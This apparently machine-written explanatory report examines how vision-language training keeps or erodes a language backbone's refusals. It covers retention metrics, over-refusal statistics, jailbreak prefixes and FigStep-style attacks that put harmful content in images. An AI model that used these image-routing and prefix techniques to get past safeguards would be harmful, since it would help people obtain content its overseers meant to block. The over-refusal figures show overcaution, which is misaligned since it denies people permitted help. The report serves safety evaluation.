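# How the choice of language backbone shapes refusal rates in adapter-built vision-language models

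## Language backbones and where their refusals come from

A vision-language model takes an image and some text as input and writes text in reply. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model, called the language backbone, through a small trained module called the adapter. Many papers call the adapter a projector or connector. Developers then train the combination on images paired with text.

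Many language models decline some requests, such as a request for a scam email. A model's refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that it declines. Some backbones went through long training to refuse, some learned to refuse incidentally from the conversations they were trained on, and some had no such training. How much of this behavior carries over to the vision-language model depends partly on how developers build that model and partly on how the backbone learned to refuse.

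### Three parts, two training stages

*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture that most of these models share. The image encoder, often CLIP, divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The adapter converts each list into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's text as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the user sends no image, the adapter is not used, and the language model produces the reply alone, with the weights it has after training. Researchers can therefore give the same written request to a backbone and to the vision-language model built on it.

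The usual training recipe comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, a model built on the chat model Vicuna. The first stage froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter, on 595,000 captioned images. The second stage kept the encoder frozen and trained the adapter and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. GPT-4 had written the answers from captions and object positions, without access to the images. Both stages train the model to predict the answer in the data, token by token, so the second stage moves the language model's own weights towards producing whatever kind of answer the examples contain.

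LLaVA-1.5, the version that most later work copies, keeps both stages. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the adapter's single matrix with a two-layer network and used Vicuna v1.5 as the backbone. They trained on 558,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instruction examples. Most of the instruction examples are questions about pictures, many with one-word answers, but about 40,000 are text-only ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. The first stage took around 6 hours on eight A100 processors, and the second took around 20.

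The first stage seems to do little. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) still describe the two-stage pipeline as standard, but they found that 10 to 20% of the caption data gives most of the benefit. An adapter they computed from summary statistics, without captions, did about as well as a trained one across backbones from the Vicuna, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Karamcheti and colleagues dropped the first stage and lost no performance on their benchmarks. Gröger and colleagues see the stage as a coarse alignment that places image features in a range the language model can use.

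The second stage matters more for refusals of plain text, because the first leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Some developers freeze those weights in both stages, which is a separate case. Newer recipes can change the weights more. *V-GIFT* (2026), a paper on the second stage, cites OneVision-1.5, whose developers add a round of training on the entire model between the two stages.

### Three kinds of backbone

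A base model is trained only to predict text. Its training data may well include refusals, but nobody has trained it to refuse harmful requests. An instruction-tuned backbone is further trained on example conversations, and its refusals come only from refusals in those examples. A safety-trained chat backbone was also deliberately trained to refuse harmful requests, usually with data showing which answers human raters prefer.

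Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is a base model with instruction-tuned and safety-trained versions that share its pretraining. Outside groups made the instruction-tuned versions, Vicuna v1.5 and Tulu 2, and Meta made the safety-trained version, Llama-2-chat. If two of these models at the same size refuse at different rates, the difference must come from what their makers did after pretraining.

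Builders of vision-language models have mostly chosen language backbones for reasons other than refusal behavior. When Liu and colleagues compared Vicuna with Llama-2-chat as backbones for LLaVA-1.5, they measured visual and language ability, and Vicuna v1.5 scored best overall. Karamcheti and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on their benchmarks between the Llama 2 base model and Vicuna v1.5. A builder who relies on scores like these could unintentionally end up with a very different starting level of refusal.

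### How each backbone came to refuse

Vicuna learned to refuse requests by imitating ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Some of those people had asked for toxic or otherwise unsafe things, and ChatGPT had given what Karamcheti and colleagues call "guarded" responses, such as "as an AI, I cannot comment". Vicuna learned to imitate these replies along with the rest, so the range of refusals it learned from depends on what users asked and chose to post. LMSYS acknowledged that it had not sufficiently optimised Vicuna for safety, and ran a separate filter on user inputs in its public demo. It also kept the dataset private, so outsiders cannot count the refusals in it.

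The name "Vicuna" covers several models. Versions 1.3 and 1.5 were both trained on about 150,000 ShareGPT conversations, but version 1.5 starts from Llama 2 and earlier versions start from the first Llama. A fair before-and-after comparison therefore needs the parent checkpoint, the exact weights that the vision-language model's language part started from.

Tulu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, has a better documented training history. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven sources for the model's 326,154 training examples, none of which is a dedicated safety set. ShareGPT supplies 114,046 of the examples, and much of the rest is output from OpenAI's models, so Tulu 2 presumably acquired its refusals in much the same way as Vicuna.

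Ivison and colleagues measured how often each model produced toxic text about social groups, though they did not measure refusals. The rate was 7.0% for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Tulu 2 and 0.0% for Llama-2-chat at the same size. The same base model scored 12.6% when trained on ShareGPT alone and 39.9% when trained on the group's older data mixture. Toxicity is only a rough stand-in for compliance with harmful requests, but the rates vary widely across mixtures that nobody had designed around safety. This suggests that knowing a backbone is "instruction-tuned" does little by itself to predict how it will behave.

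Tulu 2+DPO is a different backbone from plain Tulu 2. It was further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and has a toxicity rate of 0.5% at 7B. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, used plain Tulu 2 alongside Llama-2-chat because the two have the same architecture but only Llama-2-chat had already been trained with human feedback.

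Llama-2-chat's refusals are the most deliberate of the group. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models, describes three steps:

1. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, and then wrote safe answers to them. Meta fine-tuned the model on these pairs, and moved on after only a few thousand.
2. Annotators compared several of the model's answers to such prompts and picked the safest. Meta trained a reward model to predict their choices, then trained the chat model to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applied here to safety.
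3. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of harmful prompts, collected the safer answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. It kept the new answer only where the reward model scored it above the old one.

The report's example of the effect is a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model, which had only supervised training, wrote the email, but a later version declined after safety RLHF. Meta also trained six variants on different amounts of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. Average safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, while helpfulness scores stayed level. These scores come from Meta's own reward models, so they indicate the direction of the effect more than a refusal rate.

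Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound risky, became more common as the safety data grew. It stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

Meta changed its approach somewhat for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes safety training meant to reduce both answers that violate policy and false refusals. Meta collected adversarial prompts and "borderline" prompts, which closely resemble the adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer, and used both kinds in supervised training and in DPO. The refusals of Qwen's chat versions also come from post-training by their maker, Alibaba.

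### Backbones differ before any image is involved

SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals in text-only models, allows a direct comparison. For this test, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote or gathered 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and put them to 56 models. A fine-tuned language model then classed each reply as fulfilment if it gave substantial help with the request, and as refusal otherwise. A disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as fulfilment. The figures below are fulfilment rates, so the refusal rate is 100% minus each figure.

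| Model | Share of unsafe requests fulfilled | With a system prompt stressing safety | With the chat formatting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 14% | 2% | 44% |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 12% | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B (chat) | 35% | 19% | 33% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 35% | – | – |

Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, the two 7B models in the table, share a base model, but Vicuna fulfilled two and a half times as many unsafe requests. This difference is consistent with their training histories and with Meta's own test on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, in which human raters found fewer violations from Llama-2-chat than from Vicuna. However, Meta chose both the prompts and the rating guidelines.

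The Llama 3 results are more surprising. Llama 2 70B fulfilled 12% of the requests, while Llama 3 70B fulfilled 35%, about the same as Vicuna. Vicuna's rate varied between 32% and 37% across runs and sampling settings, so the comparison is approximate. These measurements are from 2024 and the models are now old, but they show that a newer backbone need not be stricter, and that dedicated safety training does not guarantee a higher refusal rate than copied refusals do.

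SORRY-Bench includes topics such as legal advice, which nearly every model answers and many developers would want answered, so a lower refusal rate doesn't show that Meta's safety training got worse. Xie and colleagues suggest that differences between models partly reflect their makers' changing priorities, and Meta's effort to cut false refusals in Llama 3 would be one such change. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by training Llama 3 without the borderline prompts.

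The other two columns make the models harder to rank. A system prompt is a standing instruction given to the model before the user's message, and one that stressed safety took Llama-2-chat 7B from 14% down to 2%. As *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out, Meta's published safety results for Llama-2-chat relied on such a prompt, so part of the model's reputation for strictness comes from the prompt. Removing the special markers that normally surround a user's message raised the figure to 44%, worse than Vicuna. The same change barely affected Llama 3. Builders of vision-language models often adopt their own conversation format, and that change alone could remove some refusals from a backbone whose refusals depend on its original format.

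### Inherited or overwritten

One might expect a vision-language model to inherit its backbone's refusals, because they are a product of the backbone's weights and the second stage of training begins from those weights. In LLaVA-1.5, that stage is a single pass at a low learning rate over data that consists mainly of ordinary questions about ordinary pictures, with little that would teach a model to help with fraud. If the refusals do carry over, the gap in refusal rates between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna should remain largely unchanged after the conversion, and a builder who wants more refusals should start from the stricter backbone.

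Alternatively, later training might overwrite the backbone's refusal behavior. The second stage updates all of the language model's weights. About 94% of the LLaVA-1.5 examples involve an image, and nearly all of those call for a direct answer, so the model is trained mostly to answer and very rarely to decline. Lee and colleagues start from this concern, writing that the conversion often compromises safety capabilities "inherent" in the language model. If overwriting dominates, models built on strict and lenient backbones should have similar refusal rates, determined mostly by the image-text data.

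A possibility between these two is that every backbone loses refusals but the stricter ones still refuse more often. A vision-language model's refusal rate alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because a low rate may mean that training removed the refusals or that the backbone never had many.

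## How to measure the share of refusals that survives

To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator needs to measure the refusal rates of the backbone and the vision-language model on the same requests under the same conditions. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) provide a template in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They sent identical text, without images, to two families of vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, and to their underlying language models. They set the temperature to 0, so each model always picked its most probable next token.

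The full procedure has six steps:

1. Find the parent checkpoint in the developers' own documentation. The model's name is not a reliable guide.
2. Choose harmful requests that make sense without a picture, and send both models the same wording.
3. Give both models comparable system prompts, conversation formats and sampling settings.
4. Decide whether an image accompanies the requests, and keep to that decision.
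5. Send both models a second set of requests that sound risky but are harmless.
6. Have one judge, human or automated, label all the answers by the same rules.

Evaluators often skip the fifth step. XSTest, one of the sets that Zong and colleagues used, has 200 harmful questions, such as how to shoot a person, and 250 harmless ones, such as how to shoot a photo. Evaluators who use only the harmful questions can't tell whether a model has become worse at recognising harm or more willing to answer anything.

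### Retention and percentage points

Retention is the vision-language model's refusal rate on harmful requests divided by its backbone's rate on the same requests. If a backbone refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests and the vision-language model built on it refuses 76%, retention is 76/95, or 80%, and the loss is 19 percentage points.

Reporting both numbers helps. A lenient backbone whose refusal rate falls from 50% to 40% also has a retention of 80%, but it loses only 10 points and ends at a much lower rate. If retention were the same for every backbone, the stricter ones would still refuse more often after vision-language training. If that training overwrote refusals altogether, the strictest backbones would have the lowest retention.

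Retention becomes meaningless when the backbone rarely refuses. If a base model refuses 2% of requests and the vision-language model built on it refuses 6%, retention is 300%, even though the difference is only four requests in a hundred. For base models, the refusal rates themselves are more informative.

Retention also compares only totals, so it doesn't show which individual refusals survived. If the example above used 100 requests, the backbone refused 95 and answered 5. The vision-language model's 76 refusals could include up to 5 of the requests that the backbone answered, so between 71 and 76 of the original refusals survived. An evaluator who keeps both models' answers can count how many requests went from refused to answered and how many went from answered to refused.

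Small test sets give noisy refusal rates. A rate of 76% measured on 200 requests has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a gap of a few points between two backbones may be due to chance.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose the backbone in the example refuses 30% of the harmless requests that sound risky, and the vision-language model refuses 10% of them. Refusals have fallen on both sets, which suggests that the model has become more likely to answer requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, can be used to measure this change.

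Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The theory assumes that each request has a score for how dangerous it appears, and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of harmful requests form one bell curve, and those of harmless requests form another with the same spread. The distance between the two peaks is the sensitivity, d'. A higher d' means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. The position of the refusal threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is c. A higher c means that the model refuses less. The two curves may have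 different spreads in a real model, but this simplification separates changes in sensitivity from changes in the threshold, which a single refusal rate mixes together.

For the backbone, z(95%) is about 1.645 and z(30%) is about −0.524, which gives a d' of 2.17 and a c of −0.56. For the vision-language model, z(76%) is about 0.706 and z(10%) is about −1.282, which gives a d' of 1.99 and a c of 0.29. The table adds a second invented model, B, for contrast.

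| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Retention | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 95% | 30% | – | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Vision-language model A | 76% | 10% | 80% | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| Vision-language model B | 76% | 30% | 80% | 1.23 | −0.09 |

Model A separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well as its backbone did. Most of the change is in its threshold. If the threshold had moved by the same amount and d' had stayed at 2.17, the refusal rate on harmful requests would still have fallen from 95% to about 79%, so the threshold accounts for roughly 16 of the 19 lost points. Model B has the same retention but still refuses 30% of the harmless requests, so it has lost much of its ability to tell the two kinds apart.

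The difference matters when trying to restore lost refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same two formulas to 13 models under many system prompts. The prompts changed c much more, and more consistently, than d'. If this carries over to converted models, a stricter system prompt might restore many of model A's refusals but fewer of model B's. It would also make model A refuse more harmless requests again.

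### Finding the true parent

Developers often release a base model, a chat model and a vision-language model under similar names, and the chat model seems the obvious choice for the "before" measurement. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with what they took to be the backbones, pairing Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B.

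Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-Chat were trained separately from the same base model, Qwen-7B, so Qwen-Chat is not the parent of Qwen-VL-Chat. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) report in *Qwen-VL* that they initialised Qwen-VL from Qwen-7B, trained it on image-text data, and then fine-tuned it on 350,000 instruction examples to make Qwen-VL-Chat.

Qwen-VL-Chat therefore never had the refusals that Qwen-Chat learned in its own post-training, so it cannot have lost them. Comparing the two can still help a user choose between them, but it cannot show how many refusals vision-language training removed. A "retention" computed from this pair would count refusals that Qwen-VL-Chat never learned as refusals that it lost.

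Bai and colleagues built Qwen-VL from an intermediate checkpoint of Qwen-7B rather than the released model, because Alibaba was developing the two at about the same time. The intermediate checkpoint scored 49.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the final release scored 58.2. This difference probably matters little for refusals, since neither checkpoint had been through safety training, but it shows that documentation has to identify the exact checkpoint. Bai and colleagues give this detail in an appendix on text-only performance.

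### Matching the system prompt and the format

Changing the system prompt can create an apparent loss of refusals without any training. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight families of system prompt, including one that told the model to prioritize refusing unsafe requests and one that told it to prioritize answering directly. Average c rose from 0.302 under the refusing prompts to 0.553 under the answering prompts, and it increased in all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.3, typical of their averages, that shift would lower the refusal rate on harmful requests from about 80% to about 72%. An evaluator who used a refusing prompt for the backbone and an answering prompt for the vision-language model would report 90% retention even if the weights were identical.

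System prompts have a similar effect on models that take images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a safety prompt raised refusals of harmless requests, and that under one such prompt Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one set.

Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt if it had one, and otherwise a generic prompt describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant. This is a reasonable way to test models as people use them, but the two models in a pair may have received different prompts, which could explain part of any gap between them.

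The conversation format is harder to match because builders often change it. Judging by the SORRY-Bench rates for Llama-2-chat 7B, removing the chat formatting would lower apparent retention to 65% even with the weights unchanged.

One way to separate the effects of format and training is to test the backbone twice, once in its own format and once in the vision-language model's. Any drop in refusal rate between those two tests comes from the format alone. The remaining difference, between the backbone and the vision-language model in the same format, is better evidence of what training did to the weights. Users of the finished model experience both effects together, so the overall drop is also worth reporting.

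### An image with nothing in it

A text-only backbone cannot process an image, so it and the vision-language model receive the same input only if the evaluator sends text alone. Some evaluators instead attach a blank image to the vision-language model's requests and treat this as equivalent to sending only text. Pantazopoulos and colleagues, for example, used an image of white pixels to simulate text-only use.

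Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that adding a blank image usually shifts a model's refusal threshold. They sent 17 open models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, with and without a plain white canvas. None of the requests mentioned an image. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, so there were 22 settings. The threshold clearly moved in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in 7.

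Adding a blank image reduced refusals of harmful requests most in a LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint that Zong and colleagues had retrained after removing some harmful examples from its data. The model refused 61.8% of harmful requests as text alone and 29.3% with the blank image. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 20.9% to 4.8%. The threshold rose by 0.85, about as much as in the constructed example, and d' hardly changed. An evaluator who compared this model, with a blank image attached, to its text-only backbone would attribute to training a drop that the image had caused.

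In a second LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint, which Zong and colleagues had trained with added safety examples, refusals of harmful requests instead rose with the blank image, from 87.2% to 95.4%. Both checkpoints use the 7B version of Vicuna v1.5 as their backbone, so the backbone alone does not determine whether refusals rise or fall, and Zhang and colleagues do not know what does.

The image's content seems to matter little. In most settings, everyday photographs moved the threshold about as far as the blank canvas did. Neutral filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where this comparison was possible.

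These results seem to conflict with *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. That study found between 48 and 130 neurons per model that refusals depend on for harmful text, but no more than 9 for harmful images. Zhang and colleagues call its conclusion incorrect, but the two findings may be compatible. The text could largely determine which requests a model treats as more dangerous, while an image raises or lowers the threshold for refusing all of them. Either way, an evaluator cannot assume that a refusal rate measured on text will hold once a user attaches a picture, so it makes sense to compute retention on text alone and report refusal rates with an image separately.

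### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a refusal rate, and they calculate it in two ways. One method searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The other uses a classifier to judge whether the answer is unsafe. Only the first method's result equals 100% minus a refusal rate, and it depends on the list of phrases. A vision-language model trained on many one-word answers might decline with a bare "No", which a phrase list could miss.

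Zong and colleagues used both methods, and their results show that the choice of method can change the conclusion. On the harmful questions in XSTest, phrase matching found failures in 5.5% of answers from Vicuna 13B and nearly double that, 10.0%, in answers from the LLaVA-1.5 model built on it. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, found failures in 1.0% of answers from both models.

Some of the extra failures may have been answers that neither refused nor did any harm. But Llama Guard also misses harmful answers, such as a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5 wrote on request. Because of such errors, Zong and colleagues relied mainly on phrase matching. Llama Guard can also find more failures than phrase matching. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, it flagged 2.1% of Llama-2-chat's answers, while phrase matching flagged none. The model may have apologised and then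 complied, which phrase matching would count as a refusal, or Llama Guard may have been wrong.

Finer labels avoid some of this confusion. Pantazopoulos and colleagues read 1,800 answers and sorted them into refusals, neutral answers, harmful answers and answers that did not apply, such as a repetition of the question. If someone asks how to screen job candidates by race and the model explains how to prevent discrimination, the answer is neutral. It would count as a failure if a judge checked only for refusals, but as a success if the judge checked only for harm.

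Human annotators also disagree with one another. On a sample of 100 answers, their agreement was 0.674 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a model refused may be easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues had two language models label about 86,000 responses as refusals or answers, and the two agreed on 95.3%. Such agreement makes it less likely that the choice of judge explains the result, though it doesn't prove that either judge is right.

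A low failure rate can be very misleading, as with CogVLM, a vision-language model built on Vicuna v1.5 7B. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put 500 harmful questions to six open models as plain text and checked the answers by hand. CogVLM looked by far the safest because it gave prohibited answers to only 8.2% of the questions, compared with 23.8% to 83.4% for the other five models.

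Most of CogVLM's other answers, however, were not refusals. The model had trouble understanding questions that came without a picture. When Gong and colleagues asked it, without an image, how to inject malicious scripts into web pages, it replied, "There isn't a specific method mentioned in the image." They counted such replies as safe, which is fair in a test of harmful output, but treating them as refusals when calculating retention would make the model look more cautious than it was. The harmless requests help reveal this problem too, because a model that cannot follow written questions will also fail to answer those.

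The measured failure rate also depends on how many times each question is asked. Gong and colleagues asked each question five times and counted a failure if any of the five answers was prohibited. A model that gives a prohibited answer one time in ten has about a 41% chance of giving at least one in five independent attempts. Rates from this test are therefore not comparable with rates from a single answer per question.

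### Backbones that refuse everything

Requests that are very easy to refuse can hide real differences between backbones. Zong and colleagues found that Llama-2-chat 7B refused every request on AdvBench and Vicuna v1.5 7B refused 96.7%. The gap between the two models is much wider on SORRY-Bench. When Zong and colleagues added an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", Llama-2-chat failed on 7.5% of the AdvBench requests and Vicuna failed on 69.4%.

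The same problem can hide the effect of vision-language training. Suppose training raises a model's threshold by 0.85 and leaves d' unchanged. On blatant requests, of which the backbone refuses 99.9%, the vision-language model will still refuse about 98.7%, so retention will be close to 99%. On harder requests, of which the backbone refuses 50%, the vision-language model will refuse about 20%, so retention will be about 40%.

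The signal-detection formulas break down at a refusal rate of exactly 100%, because z(100%) is infinite. Zhang and colleagues apply a standard correction, as do Gupta and Tanwisuth, adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing. The result is finite but depends on the number of requests. A backbone that refuses all of 100 harmful requests gets a z(H) of about 2.58, while one that refuses all of 500 gets about 3.09, so the second appears more sensitive only because it was tested on more requests. Comparisons of backbones are better when they include harmful requests that even the strictest backbone sometimes answers.

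## When the language model stays frozen

Some builders train the adapter, and sometimes other new parts, but leave every weight of the language model unchanged. A model built this way should refuse written requests exactly as its backbone does, so its retention on text alone is 100% by design. This is no longer guaranteed when a user attaches an image.

### Why text refusals survive exactly

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the usual adapter design as a formula. The probability of an answer a, given an image x and a written question q, is:

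p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here f is the language model, emb(q) is the sequence of word vectors for the question, and Z is the sequence of vectors that the adapter produces from the image. The square brackets join the two sequences into one. Without an image, Z is empty and the right-hand side becomes f(a | emb(q)), which is the backbone on its own. If f has not changed, every possible answer, including every refusal, is exactly as likely as before.

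This only works if the system prompt and conversation format match the backbone's, since both are part of q. The input must also contain no image, because even a blank one would make Z non-empty. Finally, every layer of the language model must stay frozen.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two early examples from 2023, both connect a frozen image encoder to a frozen Vicuna. MiniGPT-4 uses a single trained linear layer between the two, while InstructBLIP uses a larger trained module that selects image features relevant to the user's instruction.

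CogVLM seems to be an exception. Gong and colleagues describe it as a frozen Vicuna v1.5 7B with additional trained weights in each layer for processing images. Its answers to plain text should therefore match Vicuna's, yet it often replied to written questions as if they were about a picture. Perhaps its conversation format differed from Vicuna's, its software sent text through the image weights, or the released version's language weights had changed. An evaluator can check a supposedly frozen model by giving it and its backbone the same text at temperature 0. The answers should match word for word, apart from small rounding differences.

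### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024 in two sizes, 11B and 90B, built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Between the language model's original layers, Meta inserted cross-attention layers where the text tokens draw on image features, so the model doesn't place image vectors in the text sequence.

Meta had described how it trained a prototype two months earlier, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*:

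| Stage | What Meta trained | Language model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on about 6 billion image-text pairs | Image encoder and adapter | Frozen |
| Further training on about 500 million images at higher resolution | Image encoder and adapter | Frozen |
| Supervised fine-tuning on conversations about images | Image encoder and adapter | Frozen, after a swap to the instruction-tuned version |
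| Preference training (DPO) and a final round of quality tuning | The "vision adapters" | Not stated, but presumably frozen |

Meta first trained the adapter with a base model, then replaced that model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned version in the third stage. The instruction-tuned model is therefore the parent checkpoint for measuring how much refusal behavior is retained, even though most of the image training happened without it.

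Meta wrote in its release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that it "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters" during adapter training. According to Meta, this kept all the text-only abilities intact and made the new models a "drop-in replacement" for Llama 3.1. Meta also mentions several rounds of post-training with added safety data, but does not repeat that the language model was frozen. If it stayed frozen during those rounds, the added safety data can only have affected replies to requests that include an image.

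In *Extracting language model only*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a Meta representative stated more directly that without an image "you will get same results as the 70B backbone". A user, mariboo, had asked why the language part of the 90B model had about 88 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Another reply explained that it adds 20 cross-attention layers to the original 80.

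Another user's code on Hugging Face gives some support for this. The user removed the image layers from the 11B model, along with eight extra entries in its vocabulary table, and the remaining weights loaded into Llama 3.1 8B without a mismatch. This shows only that the two models have the same structure. Anyone who can download both models could settle the question by comparing the weights number by number. The user also noticed that the standard chat template inserts the current date, so an evaluator who wants identical answers from the two models should set the same date for both.

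Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, gives no refusal rates, and there seems to be no published comparison with Llama 3.1 on harmful text. The case for equal refusal rates is strong, but it rests on the model's design and Meta's statements about it. Further fine-tuning could also change the model's refusals. PyTorch's *llama3_2_vision_11b* function, which loads the model for fine-tuning, keeps the original language layers frozen by default while the image parts train.

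### What freezing costs, and who still does it

Most builders train the language model because this improves performance on images. *NVLM* (2024) directly compares frozen and trained language models in a cross-attention design. Freezing prevented any loss on text tasks, but a frozen 72B model was only about as good on image tasks as a 34B model whose language part had been trained, and it was worse at reading text in images. NVLM's developers therefore trained the language model by default and added high-quality text data to protect its abilities. *NVLM* also notes that freezing works poorly in LLaVA-style designs, where the small adapter has to do all the learning.

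Several newer projects try to avoid this trade-off by adding more trainable parts beside the frozen model. *X-Fusion* (2025) gives images their own stack of layers next to the language model's. For Phi-4-Multimodal, Microsoft used LoRA, which trains small extra weight matrices alongside the frozen ones. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also combines frozen vision and language models, and blends original image features with adapted ones.

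The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) is a rare case that gives safety figures for both the backbone, Phi-4-Mini, and the finished model, Phi-4-Multimodal. GPT-4o simulated adversarial written conversations with each model and judged how many replies contained harmful content. The average was 3.75% for the backbone and 4% for the finished model. When Microsoft added known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals), the rates were 1.25% and 2.25%. If the image and speech weights are inactive on plain text, as the design seems to intend, the two models are the same on these tests and the gaps are noise. The gaps are small either way, though the tests measured harmful content rather than refusals.

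Lee, O'Neill and colleagues have revived the plain adapter design at a much larger scale, training a 50-million-parameter adapter for GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, the combined model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. Freezing therefore remains practical for builders who want to keep a backbone's text behaviour.

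### MiniGPT-4 on three backbones

MiniGPT-4 comes in versions built on different language models, and training changed only the adapter in each. Gong and colleagues tested six open models, including three of these versions, on 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then repeated the test with the harmful content in an image. The table shows the share of questions that drew a prohibited answer.

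| MiniGPT-4's backbone | Plain text | Harmful content in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| Vicuna v0 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| Vicuna v0 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |

The any-of-five rule applies to the image test and presumably to the plain questions too, so all of these rates are higher than a single attempt would give.

The backbone clearly matters in the plain-text column. This is expected when the language model is frozen, because the column in effect tests the three language models in MiniGPT-4's conversation format. Llama-2-chat's advantage is also larger than the average shows, because the average includes three topics that involve requests for expert advice, and many developers would want a model to answer at least some of those. The Llama-2-chat version failed on 67.3% of questions across those three topics, but on only 5.1% across the other seven.

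The backbone property that caused the differences is harder to identify. Both Vicuna models are version 0, which is built on the first Llama, whereas Llama-2-chat is built on Llama 2. Comparing the two 7B models therefore cannot separate the effect of Meta's safety training from that of the newer base model.

The two Vicuna models differ in size but not in version, and the larger one failed far more often. Its greater ability may be part of the reason, since a model has to understand a harmful question to answer it usefully. Gong and colleagues noticed many meaningless replies from the 7B model in the image test, though they don't report this for the plain questions.

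They attribute another gap to Vicuna's version. LLaVA-1.5 on Vicuna v1.5 13B failed on 45.4% of the plain questions, compared with 83.4% for MiniGPT-4 on Vicuna v0 13B. The sizes match, but LLaVA-1.5's developers also trained its language model. The temperatures differed too, at 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.0 for MiniGPT-4. A higher temperature makes repeated answers more varied, so five attempts are more likely to include a failure. Comparing MiniGPT-4 on Vicuna v0 13B with LLaVA-1.5 on Vicuna v1.5 7B, which failed on 57.4%, would add a difference in size to those in version, training and temperature.

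### When the image carries the harm

Llama-2-chat's advantage disappeared in the image test. The MiniGPT-4 built on it failed about as often as the one built on Vicuna 13B and more often than the one built on Vicuna 7B, though meaningless replies probably lowered the 7B version's rate. The language model's weights were the same in both tests, so the change must have come from the input.

The Llama-2-chat version had no failures on 150 text-only questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. But when the harmful content was in the image, it failed on 82% of the questions about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware.

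Five attempts per question inflate these rates but don't explain the change, since the Llama-2-chat version failed on about 60% of a 50-question subset after a single attempt with an image. The different wording of the image test doesn't explain it either. When Gong and colleagues gave the model the same information entirely as text, it failed on 30% of the subset, compared with 90% when the image carried the harmful part.

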